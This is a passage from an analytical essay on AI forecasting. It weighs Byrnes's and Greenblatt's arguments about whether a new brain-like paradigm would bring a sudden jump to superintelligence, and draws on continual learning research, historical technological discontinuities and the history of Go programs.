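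In his essay, Byrnes states as a premise, without arguing for it, that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever training and tools their developers add. He concludes that the next method will get there suddenly. A person can accept either claim without the other. Alexander, for example, allows that AGI may need a new paradigm but expects progress to continue at the old rate.

Even if language models can reach superintelligence, the cortex would still contain an undiscovered algorithm. That algorithm could still have a different scaling curve and need little compute, because neither depends on what language models can do. But language models might reach superintelligence first, and might then find the algorithm themselves. In that case the new method would improve a world that AI had already transformed.

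The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is also less striking without the premise. Byrnes starts counting when the new method does something impressive that language models can't do. As language models improve, that starting point moves closer to superintelligence, so less work remains to be counted. The new method might arrive just as quickly without the premise, but its lead over the best existing AI would be smaller. Going from obscurity to superintelligence in a year would be much less of a shock if the best language models were already nearly superintelligent than if they were still assistants.

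Byrnes has since changed how he states the premise. In an early 2026 interview on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, he said that he used to predict a "plateau" for language models, but that this was never the right word, since even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He now says that language models will never match a brain in certain respects. He also admitted that they can probably do more than he would have predicted if forced to guess in advance.

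Byrnes thinks the main thing language models lack is the ability to keep building new ideas on other new ideas. Over thousands of years, with no outside teacher, people invented language, mathematics and the world economy. He doubts that millions of language models sealed in a box for as long with no new training data could do anything similar. A model can work with a new idea in its context window, the text it can refer to while working. But he thinks that knowledge can accumulate without limit only in the weights, the network's internal settings, and that language models have no good way of updating those by themselves.

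This is hard to test. In the comments on his later post *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes wrote that he finds it hard to turn the limitation into concrete predictions. He is confident that language models could not wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but that prediction is no help in the next few years.

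Byrnes made a more testable remark in the interview, that language models were much better at imitating what people do over minutes, or maybe hours, than over days, weeks and months. That remark already looks weaker, because METR has since measured time horizons of more than three working days, and language models have produced new results in mathematics. Neither development refutes him, because he expects language models to solve many hard problems by combining ideas that people already have. But his premise becomes harder to distinguish from the opposite view when it is compatible with so much success.

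Byrnes had hardly changed his view of the jump itself. He told Shapira that he still expected the next paradigm to go from almost unknown to "radical superintelligence" in a year or two, or less, and that self-improvement had little to do with it. Shapira compared current AI to aeroplanes and the next kind to rockets. Byrnes liked the comparison, and added that inventing a heat tile for a rocket does nothing for aeroplanes. Part of a new AI paradigm might likewise not improve language models, so people would dismiss it until somebody had the other parts. Alexander's example of the airspeed record supports the opposite view, because jets did the same job as propellers and people could compare them at every stage. The two sides disagree largely about whether a new AI method would be more like a jet or a rocket.

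### The computing power already built

Fast progress can lead to a larger jump when a method from outside the existing trend arrives, even though it makes an invention within the trend less important. Companies are filling data centres with chips for language models, and most of those chips could run a different architecture.

Language models went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and developers spent part of those five years building huge data centres and training enough experts. Byrnes points out that the next paradigm won't have to wait for either. He expects that almost as soon as human-level AI exists, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed.

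If he is right about the training compute, a company with a cluster that can do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days could train a human-level system from scratch 50 times a day. Researchers could try changes that would otherwise take years to test.

The longer the new method takes to arrive, the more hardware there will be. If the compute in the largest training runs keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, the figure used in the previous section, those runs will use about 69 times as much in three years. Slower growth would reduce that number, but the chips companies had already bought would still be there.

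This part of the case doesn't depend much on Byrnes's unusual estimates. If the new method needs only ten chips, the first human-level system won't need a data centre, but existing data centres could run millions of copies soon afterwards. If it needs thousands of times more, the first system will need data centres too, and already having them avoids the delay of building them. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, who thinks a gaming GPU is far too small, still expects that companies could scale a working prototype up to the largest systems within a year. He cites as a precedent the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which became central to training at every leading company during 2025.

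A new architecture would face some practical obstacles. Chipmakers have probably been adapting their chips to transformers, so a very different algorithm might run less efficiently on them. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that a brain-like network would have a huge number of long-distance connections, and that current chips are much better at arithmetic than at moving data. Companies are also already using their chips for language models. They would gladly reassign them to a method that was clearly better, but probably not to one that only looked promising.

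### Greenblatt's replies

The most detailed criticism came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects fairly gradual progress even under a new paradigm, so his argument doesn't depend on language models reaching superintelligence. If AGI comes before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65% chance that scaled-up language models will have been the key method, but he puts only about a 30% chance on superintelligence coming basically from scaling them.

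Greenblatt mainly argues that a weaker version of the new method will come first. Developers might combine it with language models, and its early gains would then become part of the existing trend, perhaps making it steeper. He also expects any new method to be very expensive when it first works. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

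Byrnes agrees the method will work badly before it works well. But he thinks the bad versions will only do things language models can already do, and that the first impressive version will be almost finished. Another commenter objected that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations, each useful by itself. If there are 20 of them, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre AGI, and then need years to find the rest.

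This is a good reason to doubt that the algorithm is all-or-nothing, but an innovation can be useful to an animal without being useful to an AI company. A system with the intelligence of a rat would be a major scientific achievement, but it would still be worse than a language model at everything AI companies sell. Researchers also might not find the parts in the order evolution did. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that a person who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

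Greenblatt also thinks developers could combine the new method with imitation. Even if the brain doesn't learn by copying text, a brain-like algorithm would probably do better if developers modified it and used 10²⁶ operations to train it to imitate the best human data. It would then become useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, and its abilities would rise more smoothly.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. If a module in her brain made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up, it would interfere with her learning. He therefore expects a mixture to be no better than a language model, and his claim about 0 to 30 person-years covers only what happens after that point. Greenblatt said he meant a different kind of imitation. Language models that train on random code get better at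 many other things, and he thinks people learn from one another in a similar way, only with less data and worse memory. He wrote that the important question is whether developers can find some way to use human data. Greenblatt's argument is stronger. Byrnes has shown that one crude way of adding imitation would probably fail, but many teams would be looking for a better way, and only one would have to succeed.

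The third disagreement is about efficiency. Greenblatt suggests that the missing bottleneck is the long process of getting from a system that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to one as efficient as the brain. A simple core idea wouldn't make this quick. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, yet they took many years of research, and the brain looks far more complex to him.

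Byrnes asked what all that research on language models had achieved, and Greenblatt answered that much of it was secret. Byrnes then investigated and published *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* in February 2026. He concluded that better core algorithms had made training perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the transformer itself and the correction of one early mistake about model size. Most other gains came from better data, longer context windows and fitting the software to the hardware. Byrnes thinks this suggests that people get close to the limit of a method fairly quickly once they have it. He expects this to happen even faster with a brain-like method, because it wouldn't depend on collecting data and each experiment would need little compute.

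Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly, he isn't an expert on the subject, and one case is weak evidence. Commenters also thought his total was too low, and one listed more than a dozen recent innovations that the research behind his estimate hadn't tested. Even if the tenfold figure is right, it can support either side, because it could mean that language models started out close to their limit, as Byrnes thinks, or that improvements are hard to find. Closing Greenblatt's 1,000-fold gap would take about 26 years at 30% a year, or five years at Amodei's guess of 4× a year.

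Existing data centres might make the gap matter less. If the inefficient version needed a thousand times the commenter's figure for a human lifetime, training it would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, only three times as many as the imitation run Greenblatt suggested. A large company could do that without waiting for better algorithms. In this middle case, human-level AI would arrive abruptly but be expensive, with few copies at first and years of efficiency gains still to come.

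### Where the exchange stands

Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He said this number wasn't very stable and that he might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. This scenario is also much narrower than Byrnes's prediction, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt put the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any time before extremely advanced superintelligence. He thought people in AI safety were somewhat underrating this possibility.

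Neither has persuaded the other. After his work on algorithmic progress, Byrnes returned to the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* to say that he stood by what he had written. Events so far do little to settle the disagreement, because he expects the new method to look unimportant until shortly before the jump, so both sides would predict no sign of it yet.

Greenblatt thinks the huge investment in AI counts against the sudden picture, because the gradual picture gave reason to expect such investment before superintelligence and the sudden one gave no particular reason to. He treats this as evidence of about two to one, enough to lower a 50% belief in the sudden picture to 33%. A working early version of a new method would be much better evidence. Greenblatt would be right if it were useful but expensive and took several years to pass the best humans. Byrnes predicts at most two years between its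 first impressive result and superintelligence.

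## The case that progress will stall without a new architecture

Byrnes predicts a sudden jump because he thinks language models lack something that another method would supply. Some well-known researchers agree that something is missing, but conclude that progress towards human-level AI will slow or stop until somebody finds a new architecture or makes another breakthrough of that size.

A breakthrough's effect depends on how far the old method would have gone without it, so a smooth trend can't show that the breakthrough was unimportant. Suppose a score stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year, but the present method is running out, so its next yearly gains would be 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, halving each year. The score would never pass 120. If a new method takes over after the first year and adds 10 points a year, the graph shows a straight line, and the breakthrough seems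 to have changed nothing. Yet after three years it accounts for 12.5 of the 130 points, and the score could not have passed 120 without it.

### Language and the physical world

Yann LeCun considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. LeCun received the Turing Award in 2018 and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. In Seoul in October 2026, he said the next breakthrough would come from systems that can understand, predict and act in the physical world, according to Jo (2026) in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*.

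LeCun accepts that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but thinks most information about the real world is much harder to predict. Like Byrnes, he points to teenagers, who learn to drive quickly, while nobody has built a fully self-driving car. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported these remarks in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). AMI Labs is developing "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, calls the design the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. It predicts an abstract summary of what will happen and ignores details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

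LeCun doesn't expect a jump like the one Byrnes describes. He said on the same day that AI will advance gradually in many fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear. He also said that outside mathematics and software, current AI replays knowledge that people have already accumulated. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported both remarks in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants a bigger change than LeCun does. According to Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else.

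### Models that stop learning

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build AI that never stops learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they object that developers train a language model once and then freeze its weights.

They think this matters because the world is far more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. Anything a system learns is therefore a rough approximation that suits some situations, and the system has to adjust in others. Javed's example is people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet.

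AI companies try to cover more situations by generating artificial training data. Sutton calls this a big mistake, because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one, and Javed adds that human experts have to decide which data is good. One of the hosts objected that newer self-driving car companies had successfully trained mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep finding and fixing the differences between the simulation and the road. A laborious approach can still succeed, though, and companies with enough money may pay for the labour.

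Sutton also calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimates that they amount to 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He doesn't explain how he reached the estimate.

### Why new learning overwrites old

Continual learning would let a model keep what it learns during use. Changing the weights after release is easy, but it tends to damage what the model already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

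Training a neural network on a new task can make it worse at an old one. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, both equal to 5. It answers question 1 with a + b, and the correct answer is 10. It answers question 2 with a alone, and the correct answer is 8. Training on question 2 moves a from 5 to 8, which corrects the second answer but changes the first to 13. Setting a to 8 and b to 2 would get both right, but training on question 2 alone never changes b. In a large network, most weights help with many tasks, and each update only reduces the error on the current examples.

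Developers can avoid the problem by training on old and new material together, but this is too expensive to do often. Javed mentions that the coding company Cursor updates one of its models with data from many users at once. He counts this as continual learning, but it doesn't help someone who wants to teach their own copy of the model something specific.

Networks that keep training can also lose the ability to learn. Sutton's group calls this loss of plasticity and thinks human-level AI will require solving it, according to Amii, the Alberta research institute where he is a fellow. Making models larger may not help. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

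For now, companies use workarounds, such as letting a model keep notes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called "dreaming", in which Claude reorganises and corrects its notes without any change to its weights. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, summarises a test on the video game Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 note files in 10,000 steps, many of them soon useless, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files and won four badges, and Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game. Better models seem to get much more out of the same workaround, so continual learning in the strict sense may be less necessary than it looked.

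### Google's sleep framework

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) try to store new knowledge in a model's weights. In their account, an ordinary transformer has two levels of memory. Attention handles the current text, which the model loses when the session ends, and the other weights hold what it learned in training. Their design adds levels between these two, some of which change often and some rarely.

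Before overwriting a fast-changing level, the model "sleeps", meaning it stops taking input. It switches on a small set of new weights in the next, slower level and trains only those, until the updated model gives much the same answers as before the update. In the toy example, this is like leaving a and b unchanged and adding a third weight, equal to 3, that the network uses only for question 2. The model then "dreams". It writes practice material about what it recently learned, trains a separate copy of itself on each piece, and gets a reward if the copy improves.

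One experiment used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from the model's training. A model that relied on its context alone did much worse when it had to learn both in sequence than when it learned each separately. Adding three stages of consolidation nearly eliminated this drop.

Another experiment tested whether models could answer questions about passages they had studied but could no longer see. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

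| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary further training | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL, an earlier method that also uses self-written material | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, ordinary transformer | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the gain came without a new architecture. With one passage, the full system scored 17 points more than a model that hadn't studied, and the ordinary transformer got 16.2 of those points. SEAL had already reached 14.8. The extra memory levels added 0.8 points with one passage and 1.9 with 200. They may matter more when there is more to remember, but two results are too few to establish a trend.

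These are early results. The models had at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading ones. The model studied the 200 passages in a single training run, and the language test used a sequence of only two. A worker learns thousands of lessons over years, many of them skills rather than facts. Behrouz and colleagues suggest reserving the new weights in advance and switching them on in stages, but a model that learned for long enough could use up the reserve.

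### A new architecture or an addition

Javed doubts that anyone could add continual learning to a finished model. He and Sutton want to give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. They also want to keep adding random units so the network doesn't lose plasticity. The network has to learn those rates while it learns everything else, so training must start from scratch. But when the hosts asked whether this could work for language models, Javed said "absolutely". A company might therefore need an expensive new training run but not a new architecture. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes Sutton's more ambitious full plan, a system in which every component learns continually and which keeps creating its own abstractions.

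Today's products lack continual learning, but this is weak evidence that it is technically out of reach. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that the obstacle may be economic. Each customer would need a separate copy of the model, and whatever that copy had learned would be lost when the next model came out a couple of months later. Another commenter pointed out that nobody will bother to teach an AI a task if it needs 500 to 1,000 demonstrations and a person needs only 5 to 10.

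So far, continual learning looks more like something developers could add to the transformer than a reason to replace it. If that holds for large models, the breakthrough in continual learning might be an ordinary upgrade to the transformer.

### The evidence from 2026

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 many people in the industry thought AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became 100 times more reliable, gained continual learning or received some other major architectural improvement. Two months later, tens of thousands of programmers were using Claude Opus 4.5 and finding they could leave it to do large projects. As far as Wiblin knew, nobody had made any progress on continual learning or world models. The best explanation he had heard for the improvement was more data, more compute and more reinforcement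 learning.

Time horizons have kept growing since then and now exceed three working days. This refutes the claims that language models had already stalled in late 2025 and that long software tasks would require continual learning.

Results in mathematics refute another form of the view, that language models can only repeat what people have written. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (the unit distance problem). In July, Wiblin said he wasn't sure what to make of this, since the model had worked methodically through possible approaches, using ingredients already in the mathematical literature. He was also a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. His comments are out of date, because AI has since solved much harder and more famous problems.

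LeCun's version of the argument is still tenable because he makes an exception for mathematics and software. The exception is reasonable because programs can check proofs and code, and training reasoning models depends on such checks. His view implies slower progress where automatic checks don't exist. It also covers robots and cars, which METR's computer tasks don't test.

A defender of the stalling view could also distinguish between solving a problem and inventing the concepts needed to state it. A model that can draw on every published theorem and try thousands of combinations might settle most open conjectures and still never invent anything like probability theory. The 2026 results don't rule this out. But unless defenders of the view say in advance what would count as a new concept, they can discount any result afterward.

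The best evidence for the stalling view comes from messy work. Wiblin describes an AI that managed a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés run by people fail too, and Wiblin thinks models are clearly improving at this kind of work. But nobody has a good way to tell whether they are improving at it faster or slower than at tidy tasks, so AI could become superhuman at programming long before it can run a small business.

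Even if language models have no inherent limit, progress could slow for lack of chips. Wiblin expects AI companies to be using a huge fraction of the world's chip production by 2030, after which they couldn't increase training compute as quickly.

### How long the wait might be

Even if AGI does need a new architecture, Alexander argues that it might come soon. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that he also applied to the AI trend as a whole. Suppose the transformer's era will last L years, T of which have passed, and that today is a random moment within it. The fraction T/L is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The era lasts at least t more years if T/L is no greater than T/(T + t), so

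chance of lasting t more years = T / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote. The chance that it lasts another nine years is 9/18, so the median wait for a successor is nine years. The chance that it lasts another three is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor within three years. For a change as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. These odds are enough to refute the claim that AGI must be far off if it needs a new paradigm.

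This forecast is very weak because it comes from a single interval that hasn't ended. The same formula gives a 5% chance of a successor within six months and a 5% chance of waiting more than 171 years. The answer also depends on what counts as a comparable breakthrough. If reasoning models count, the interval starts in 2024 and the median wait is two years. The formula also assumes that today is a random moment in the interval, and it may not be, since people ask about the next paradigm when they have some reason to think one is due. A different method does give a figure close to 25%. If breakthroughs arrived at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 28%.

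More researchers should shorten the wait. Alexander accepts that the next idea may be harder to find, but says that growth in a field usually makes up for this, and AI research has grown unusually fast. The same rule can be applied to total research effort instead of years. If effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so, the world will match all the effort so far in 2.7 more years. The median wait would then fall from nine years to 2.7, and the 25% point from three years to about one. AI that does research could shorten the wait further.

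But that calculation should count only researchers who are looking for a successor to the transformer. By Alexander's own account, the leading labs are not doing so for now, and Javed says he sees no research group that believes in the very efficient systems he wants to build. If most of the new researchers are refining transformers, the wait may be much closer to nine years, or longer.

The nine-year median is also hard to reconcile with Alexander's expectation that the labs would find a replacement within months if scaling stopped working. Both can be right only if someone has already invented the replacement and the labs just need to scale it up. Javed thinks that even then, results would almost certainly get worse before they got better, and that the big labs are too tied to their products to accept that.

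## Whether new methods start weak or arrive strong

If a new method does worse than the old one at first, as Javed expects, most people will keep using the old one until the new one catches up. Suppose the old method scores 100 and gains 10 points a year, while the new one starts at 60 and gains 30. They meet after two years, at 120. The best available score never jumps, but from then on it rises three times as fast as before.

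The trend breaks if something stops people from using the new method when it catches up with the old one. Suppose the new method lacks an essential feature for another year. By then it has reached 150 and the old method 130, so the best available score jumps by 20 points, or two years of progress at the old rate, even though both methods improved steadily. Byrnes expects a break because he thinks a brain-like method will do nothing useful until it is nearly complete. Greenblatt expects people to find uses for weak early versions, so the trend would bend upward without a jump.

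### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies to judge how likely one is in AI. It collected inventions that seemed sudden, such as the cotton gin, and found historical data on what each one improved. It then compared the progress at every new data point with what the earlier trend predicted. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the measure is 95 years ahead of the earlier trend.

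The researchers examined 38 trends. They called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it. Twenty trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had a large, robust one. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive.

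Twelve out of 38 is 32%, but this is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 had a big jump and guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 4 out of 50, or 8%. This figure is rough because he relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement.

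These rates are also hard to apply to AI, because the study measured jumps in years of earlier progress and AI's trend is so steep. At METR's latest pace, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by ten billion, from 27 hours to about 30 million years. An invention worth two years of AI progress would be extraordinary, but the study wouldn't have counted it. It found no jump of more than ten years in either of its AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, but that doesn't rule out smaller jumps that would matter.

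Whether a new method causes a jump also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph advanced the speed of short messages by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for texts of more than about 1,400 words. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that measures of a single product feature, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while all other measures averaged 0.7. If AI is similar, a new architecture is more likely to cause a jump on one benchmark than on a broad index.

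Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such changes, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. One of the 14 was the airspeed record, which Alexander uses as an example of a trend that continued through several changes of technology. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, put the record 19 years ahead of its trend, and average growth went from 16 miles per hour a year to 129. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

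Aeroplanes show how a method can improve gradually and still break a trend. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged six years later, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes got faster and flew further for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1919 a plane first crossed without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. People who followed aviation could have seen this coming, but nobody could have predicted it from the trend in ship speeds.

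Byrnes's brain-like method would resemble the plane, since it would improve for years on toy problems while language models held all the records. But unlike shipbuilders, who couldn't make a liner faster by adding parts of a plane, AI developers may be able to add part of a new learning method to a language model. Greenblatt's prediction of a smoother rise depends partly on this being possible.

### Translation and the transformer

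Machine translation is probably the clearest recent case in AI of a very different method replacing an established one. Until 2014 the best systems were complicated, with many hand-designed parts. Then researchers trained neural networks to do the whole task, and these soon did better. Google began switching its translation service to them in 2016. Two years was quick for the time, but slow enough for people in the field to watch the new systems catch up.

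The transformer replaced the LSTM with less disruption. In an online debate, Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that a graph of language models' perplexity (another way of expressing loss) shows basically no break when the transformer arrived. The slope may have steepened by a factor of less than two, but the graph's method of measurement also changes at about that time, which could explain the difference.

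One reason for the smooth graph is that the transformer's parts arrived separately. Researchers introduced attention for machine translation about three years before the 2017 paper, which combined it with several further improvements. Kwa also thinks the transformer's main advantage was that it made better use of large amounts of compute, which people were only beginning to use. Its large gain in compute efficiency therefore appeared over several years as models grew.

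Kwa gave even odds that another big architectural invention with better returns to compute would change only the rate of AI progress, without a sudden jump, and thought that any jump might be small. If powerful AI takes until about 2033 and needs such an invention, he thought somebody would probably find it in 2027, it would overtake the transformer in 2029, and AI would then improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He estimated that progress would have to become about eight times as fast for an invention to lead to an AI takeover within a year.

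His opponent in the debate objected that performance can improve smoothly even when the design changes completely. Nobody invented the car by improving horses, yet by Kwa's account the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. The opponent argued that a new technology starts out promising but bad, people tinker with prototypes, and it becomes commercially viable as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. This is the crossing in the opening example. So the next architecture could be quite unlike a transformer even if no graph shows when it took over.

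### Two readings of Go

Byrnes and Greenblatt both use the board game Go as evidence. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took at least 30 years to improve from human beginner level to better than the best human player. Most attention goes to the last two of those years, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo programs passed the top professionals.

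The table shows their Elo ratings from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). A lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning.

| Version | Match or publication | Used human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Yes | 4,858 |
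| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | No | 5,185 |

The best candidate for a break comes before the first row. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) gives Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program, a rating of about 1,900. But much of the 1,200-point gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo came from hardware. The 2015 version of AlphaGo was rated about 2,180 with one graphics chip and 3,140 with 176. Older programs often ran on far less hardware. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, lists a 2014 event played on two-core laptops, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in October 2015. The older methods might not have used all those chips as well, so AlphaGo's design deserves some of the credit for what the hardware added.

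After that, progress was fast but fairly steady. AlphaGo gained about 119 points a month between the first two matches. It gained about 112 a month over the next ten months, although DeepMind changed both the training method and the network in that time.

Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty comes before human level, and he cites the training of programs like AlphaGo Zero as evidence. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. That network played better at first, but the self-taught one beat it within 24 hours. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match. Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors.

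Greenblatt measures the same climb in compute instead of hours. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), he expresses skill in standard deviations above the median. A player two standard deviations above is better than about 98% of players, and one three above is better than 99.9%. By his reading of the published training curve, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40. He counts that as a gain of 1.9 standard deviations for a bit less than three times the compute, or about 4 per tenfold increase. A single training run can make progress look too fast, so he widens the estimate to between 2 and 4.

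Replying to Byrnes, Greenblatt defined a skilled player as 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one as 7.5 above it, which is 3 beyond the best human. The difference is 5.5. If each tenfold increase in compute adds s standard deviations, then

required increase in compute = 10^(5.5/s)

For s = 4 this is about 24-fold, and for s = 2 about 560-fold. Greenblatt gave 30-fold to 300-fold, which is somewhat narrower than his rates imply, but the difference hardly matters for an estimate he made by eye. He expects slower returns, of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, once AI matches top humans in fields such as AI research. The table applies each rate to the new method, assuming its effective compute grows 11.6-fold a year, the rate used earlier for today's models.

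| Standard deviations per tenfold compute | Compute needed, skilled to strongly superhuman | Time at 11.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24× | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 560× | 2.6 years |
| 1.2 | 38,000× | 4.3 years |

These times assume that the new method already uses the largest available cluster when it reaches skilled human level. If it needs very little compute, as Byrnes believes, a company doesn't have to wait for a larger cluster. His guess for the first human-level training run was about 2 × 10²² operations, and 560 times that is 1.1 × 10²⁵. A cluster that does 10²⁶ operations in 100 days could finish that in 11 days. The same improvement could therefore take 11 days or two and a half years, depending on how much unused compute is available when it starts.

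The later history of Go supports Greenblatt's expectation that a method is expensive when it first works. Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* that in 2020 the open-source project KataGo cut the compute needed to train a very strong program from scratch by a factor of 40. Training that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented compute. If KataGo's reduction took the three years after AlphaGo Zero, efficiency improved about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, closing the 1,000-fold efficiency gap that Greenblatt suggested for brain-like AI would take between five and six years.

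Greenblatt's lower rate of 1.2, however, is based mostly on language models, including the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams, so Byrnes has no reason to accept it for a method that learns differently. Go is the better precedent for his case, and its returns were two to three times as high.

AlphaGo Master is evidence on another part of their dispute, whether developers could mix imitation into a new method. It used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 online, nine months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Master later lost to Zero by 89 games to 11, so human data wasn't necessary and may have held it back. But the mixture was still far better than the old method, with Master over 1,100 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Byrnes, by contrast, expects a mixture of imitation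 and a brain-like method to be no better than a language model.

Greenblatt also argued that Byrnes's analogy implies a less sudden future than Byrnes predicts. If language models are like the older Go programs, he argued, they will automate a substantial share of human work before the new method overtakes the best people, and overtaking them will take a year or two and vast amounts of compute. Byrnes had already called the analogy imperfect.

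### What labs and outsiders see

Reasoning models arrived gradually for OpenAI's staff but suddenly for almost everyone else. The company had its prototype in November 2023, when news reports described a project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems. OpenAI released o1-preview to the public ten months later, and in just over three months, by the end of December 2024, it had also released o1 and announced o3. Greenblatt estimates that each model was about one standard deviation better at competitive programming than the one before, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

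Any delay before release turns smooth progress into a jump, and the jump is larger when progress is faster. Suppose a lab keeps ten months of progress secret. When the time horizon was doubling about every seven months, the release would have raised the public record about 2.7-fold. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the release would raise the record almost sevenfold. Competitors' releases would reduce the surprise if those labs used the same method, but not if only one lab had it.

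Apart from secrecy, progress can look sudden because labs release models at intervals, so even a steady improvement reaches the public in steps. Early results can also be public but go unnoticed, because few people can tell which weak method will become strong. DeepMind waited three months to announce that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui, but researchers had already been publishing on neural networks for Go.

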